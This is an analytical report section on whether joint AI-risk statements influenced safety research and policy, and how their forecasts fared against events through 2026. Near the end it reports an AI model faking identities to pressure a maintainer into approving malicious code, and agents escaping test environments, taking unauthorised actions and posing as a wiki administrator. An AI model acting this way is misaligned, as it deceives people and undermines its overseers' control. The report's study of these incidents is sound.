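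### Other explanations for the growth

Juric and colleagues searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked rise in safety research from 2015, the year of FLI's letter. The letter could explain the timing, but deep learning could explain it equally well. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publications accelerated after 2015 in all five AI subfields it covers, probably because of deep learning and larger datasets. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds growth in safety papers from 2016 and also attributes part of it to deep learning.

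The topics of the research are a better guide than its dates to whether the statements shaped it. Juric and colleagues found that the main source of growth was interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, and that practical uses in areas such as medicine and transport motivated much of the work. Two topics closer to the long-term half of FLI's agenda, AI that accepts interruption and AI that cheats to obtain its reward, got less attention than the others.

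Thousands of people signed the 2015 letter, but four years later only nine of the 2,701 papers at the three big conferences were about safety in the narrow sense. David Krueger, who later proposed the CAIS statement, co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which says that he and his co-author knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still calls AI safety a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own.

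The 2017 Asilomar principles came in the middle of this slow period, and the order of events alone can't show that they caused what followed. FLI had drawn the principles largely from earlier documents, and the 2015 grants were still running. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) mentions both of FLI's conferences in its account of researchers' campaigning and lists research centres that opened around that time. One of them, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, opened in August 2016, before the Asilomar meeting, and its founder, Russell, had been arguing for such work for years.

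The sharpest rise at the conferences came between 2023 and 2024, so the CAIS statement of May 2023 deserves more attention as a possible cause. It can't explain anything in the 2023 row of the table, because the submission deadlines for all three conferences had passed before CAIS published it. The 2024 papers are the first it could have prompted.

However, these papers are also among the first that researchers could write with easy access to capable language models, which most of the new work needs. Silva found that 72 per cent of safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about deception by AI, controlling untrustworthy AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. The same four topics make up 4.3 per cent of the papers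 in the LessWrong count, which includes 2026.

Concern about extinction may still have had an effect. Someone who fears losing control of AI may well decide that studying how neural networks work is most useful, and may not mention that fear in the paper's abstract. But if the statement had been the main cause, one would expect more papers on the dangers its drafters described.

The geography of safety research is another reason to doubt that the statements shaped it. Americans and Europeans organised the main statements up to 2023. ETO's *AI safety*, which uses the broad definition, reports that between 2019 and 2024 the number of articles with American authors grew by 66 per cent, those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent and those with Indian authors by 1,481 per cent. China and India started from lower bases, but safety research still spread fast in places where the statements had relatively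 few signatories, which suggests that much of it followed the growth of AI.

### Making research respectable or redirecting it

One view is that the statements mainly made existing work respectable. MIRI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Cambridge centre CSER were all studying long-term risk before 2015, and research on verification is older still. On this view, the letter let people who were already interested say so without embarrassment, and made it easier for funders to justify supporting them. The researcher at Asilomar who had hidden his safety work from his professor would be a typical example. Open Philanthropy's staff listed greater "perceived legitimacy" among the programme's likely benefits, though they could not say how large that benefit was.

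The other view is that the statements changed what people worked on. The best evidence is the nine promising projects that probably needed FLI's money. Dietterich told FLI that his grant would "launch work" on how AI can behave cautiously in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. He had thought talk of extermination by machines closer to science fiction, so the programme was reaching beyond people who already feared that outcome. A slow start is only weak evidence against this view, because a professor who changes direction in 2016 may need several years to train students and publish with them.

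The two effects are hard to separate because respectability can attract money. Open Philanthropy's decision is the clearest example. Its staff cared about the letter because of who had signed it. The LessWrong count shows the later scale of that money, with authors thanking Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers and FLI in eight. The comparison is a little unfair to FLI, whose first grants had mostly ended before the period the count covers.

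The evidence suggests that the 2015 letter modestly redirected research effort, mostly among a few dozen teams and one important foundation, but not that it deserves much credit for the hundreds of papers researchers now publish each year. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified connection to a safety organisation or funder that the compilers tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check did, or 16 per cent. The compilers missed some connections, but most of the growth clearly came from people outside the community that had organised the statements. The statements may have made the subject more respectable to those people, or they may have been responding to strange behaviour they saw in language models.

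Respectability also has not brought AI safety and ethics research together. The 2015 agenda covered jobs, law and machine ethics alongside superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines 6,442 papers on safety and ethics and finds two largely separate communities, with 83 per cent of connections within one or the other and only a small number of researchers linking them.

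### Effects on policy

The 2017 principles influenced legislation more clearly than research. In 2018 both houses of California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting all 23 principles, with no votes against. A nearly identical resolution followed in 2023. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is the official analysis of the second resolution.

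This is an explicit endorsement by a government body, but the resolution imposed no duties on companies and set aside no money. No organisation registered support or opposition before the 2023 hearing. The resolution's supporters also seem to have thought the list covered more than it did. The sponsor said it included fairness, although none of the 23 principles is about fair treatment by AI. The committee's staff wrote that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, but no principle mentions corporate profits. Legislators, like the participants at Asilomar, could endorse all 23 without deciding what any of them required.

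Six weeks after the CAIS statement's release, the same analysis quoted it in full as a sign of public concern. The staff then conceded that the resolution did "not speak specifically to the existential threat". They could have pointed to principle 21, which explicitly mentions existential risks.

Political leaders also used the CAIS statement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a few days before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A single sentence from hundreds of experts is convenient for a speech, and both leaders used it to support plans for international cooperation on AI. But politicians may quote a statement after they have already made up their minds. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April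 2023, a month before the CAIS statement.

That taskforce grew into Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 50 technical staff, the most of any entry in the 2025 analysis of safety organisations. Public warnings can now affect research through policy, and a government institute can pay for far more research than FLI's grants did. ChatGPT and FLI's pause letter both came early enough to have influenced the decision to set up the taskforce, though, while the extinction statement came too late.

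## How the statements' expectations about AI have held up

Most of the joint statements are hard to check because they contain few predictions and almost no dates. For example, nothing that has happened since 2023 could refute the sentence on extinction, because a risk can be real even if the event may never happen. But several of the texts state or imply expectations that a reader can compare with events up to early December 2026.

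In the table, "borne out" means the expected thing has happened, "contradicted" means something incompatible with it has happened, and "not yet tested" means the event that would decide the matter has not occurred. Some entries are advice or descriptions, not forecasts, so each entry has its own test.

| Statement | Expectation | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | AI progress is "relatively graceful" | Has progress stayed slow enough that nobody needs to hurry? | Contradicted, if read as a forecast |
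| AAAI panel, 2009 | An intelligence explosion is doubtful | Has AI taken over AI research, with each advance bringing the next one sooner? | Not yet tested |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Large-scale loss of control is doubtful | Are people unable to stop or correct AI on a large scale? | Not yet tested |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | People may use AI in malicious software | Has anyone found such software in use? | Borne out |
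| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on AI | Would somebody who assumed a firm limit have been wrong? | Borne out |
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI is becoming competitive with people at general tasks | Do models match skilled people at many kinds of work? | Borne out for coding, not for judgement |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | Has AGI arrived, and if so by that route? | Not yet tested |
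| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Companies could be close to automating AI research | Does AI do that research without people? | Not yet tested |

### How fast AI has advanced

Horvitz and Selman's phrase "relatively graceful" was a fair description of AI's progress up to 2009, and they noticed that people were putting AI to practical use faster. But the phrase was a poor guide to progress after 2009.

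METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

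The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, because some people fail them and METR has to estimate some of the times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. If that applies to the newest models, an estimate of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

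A different objection is that tests overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasters' extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

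In newer tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them. So the pause letter's claim about "general tasks" has held up well in coding but less well in work that depends on judgement.

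### Mathematics and the advice against assuming limits

Mathematics is a good test of the 2017 advice because a computer can check a proof, which leaves little room to dispute the result. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step.

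The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the solution of the Riemann hypothesis as the end of an extraordinary six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated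 that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. One surprise doesn't show that 10 per cent was a bad estimate, but anybody who had treated the problem as beyond AI's reach was wrong.

AI did not produce the proof alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and there is still no account that a person could read and follow.

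The Asilomar participants' advice was also hard to prove wrong, because slow progress would only have made it unnecessary. The advice is one-sided and does not help with the error that Naam thinks many forecasters are making, which is to assume that AI will keep improving on schedule.

### AI speeding up its own development

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some of the evidence missing from *Pacing the Frontier*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a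 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The 80 per cent figure is the weakest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

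This undermines the 2009 panel's recorded reason for scepticism, that no existing project could lead to self-improving AI. It does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion, because METR measured only one increase in pace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make such contributions.

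Whether the process runs away depends on how much extra research each gain in speed requires. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows how to estimate this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better methods and half from bigger training runs, and training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement in methods takes nine times the labour (3²).

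Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because researchers find the easiest improvements first. On the same simple assumptions, quadrupling the original pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the labour. Such steeply diminishing returns give the 2009 sceptics a better argument than any their chairs recorded. However, AI can supply labour far faster than a company can hire people. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

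An intelligence explosion in any future year would contradict the panel's open-ended scepticism. Events could support that scepticism only if AI took over AI research and runaway progress still did not follow. The members' narrower doubts about the "foreseeable future" have held up better, since 17 years have passed without an explosion.

### The survey's doubts about scaling

Seventy-six per cent of AAAI respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and it is too early to tell whether they were right. In late 2026, models still fall short of people at judgement and so are not AGI in the usual sense, but that doesn't show that scaling will never produce it. METR's finding that computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic fits the majority's view, but the training runs were still growing.

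Among those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 76.9 per cent rated combining machine learning with logical or probabilistic reasoning as very important, another survey result that looks better now than it did then. Alpöge's proof depended on such a combination, in which a language model helped to find the argument and formal software guaranteed that it was correct. The respondents were judging what mattered for research rather than making a forecast, so they deserve only modest credit.

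### Malicious software

Horvitz and Selman had in mind malware that would study its victims for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. In November 2025, Google reported that a Russian state hacking group had used malware in Ukraine that queried a language model for commands while running. This bears out the general warning, though the program collected files and did not study anyone for months.

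Bot Mutiny reports that, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's models created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. This was closer to the deception the panel had in mind, but no criminal was involved, so it shows what AI can do rather than how criminals are using it.

### Why fast progress does not settle the question of control

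People often treat three claims as one: that AI would advance quickly, that it would speed up its own development, and that people would lose control of it. The first has proved true. There is good, though heavily redacted, evidence for the second at one company. The third depends on both AI's abilities and whether it acts against people's wishes, but time horizons, proofs and benchmark scores measure only its abilities.

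Williams recalls that in *Superintelligence* (2014) Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converted the solar system into computing hardware to do it. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, and nothing like that happened. This shows that a startling ability can arrive without the catastrophe that people had associated with it, though it doesn't refute Bostrom, who was imagining a far more powerful system with a single goal.

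METR treated acceleration and catastrophic risk as separate questions. On the day it published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, it also released *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

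AI agents have escaped restrictions. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents by September 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks and posed as one of its administrators. These incidents should worry anyone who assumed that developers could keep AI contained, but they are still far from the "large-scale" loss of control that the 2009 panel doubted.

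Speed matters to the third claim indirectly, because it leaves people less time to find and fix such faults, though it could also accelerate the research that fixes them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. By the end of 2027, people will be able to see whether a takeover came that soon.

### Whether the form of a statement affected its accuracy

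The 2009 panel's expectations have held up less well than the statements approved by the 2017 Asilomar vote, which may be partly because of how each was produced. When a few people write up a panel's discussions, they can include a firm opinion that may turn out to be wrong. The Asilomar vote kept only sentences that nearly everyone could accept. Hardly any event could contradict such sentences, so their better record doesn't show that the voters had better foresight.

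The difference could also be due to timing and membership. The Asilomar participants met eight years later, after deep learning had transformed the field, and FLI had invited people who took superintelligence seriously. AAAI appointed another panel in 2024–2025, with different members, and its text was quite different from the earlier panel's, treating loss of control as an open problem.

People making forecasts outside the joint statements have underestimated AI too. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, after one model had reached about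 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, if the old and new tasks are comparable.

With so few cases, even a perfect match between the statements' form and their accuracy would be weak evidence that form matters. Suppose there were five statements, two of them from panels, and only those two were wrong. If form had nothing to do with accuracy, the two errors would still both fall on the panels one time in ten. The real record is harder to interpret, because several verdicts are still open and the statements differ in date, subject and membership as well as form. A fair test would need researchers from the same pool to answer the same dated questions at the same time, some as a panel, some by vote and some by signing a text.
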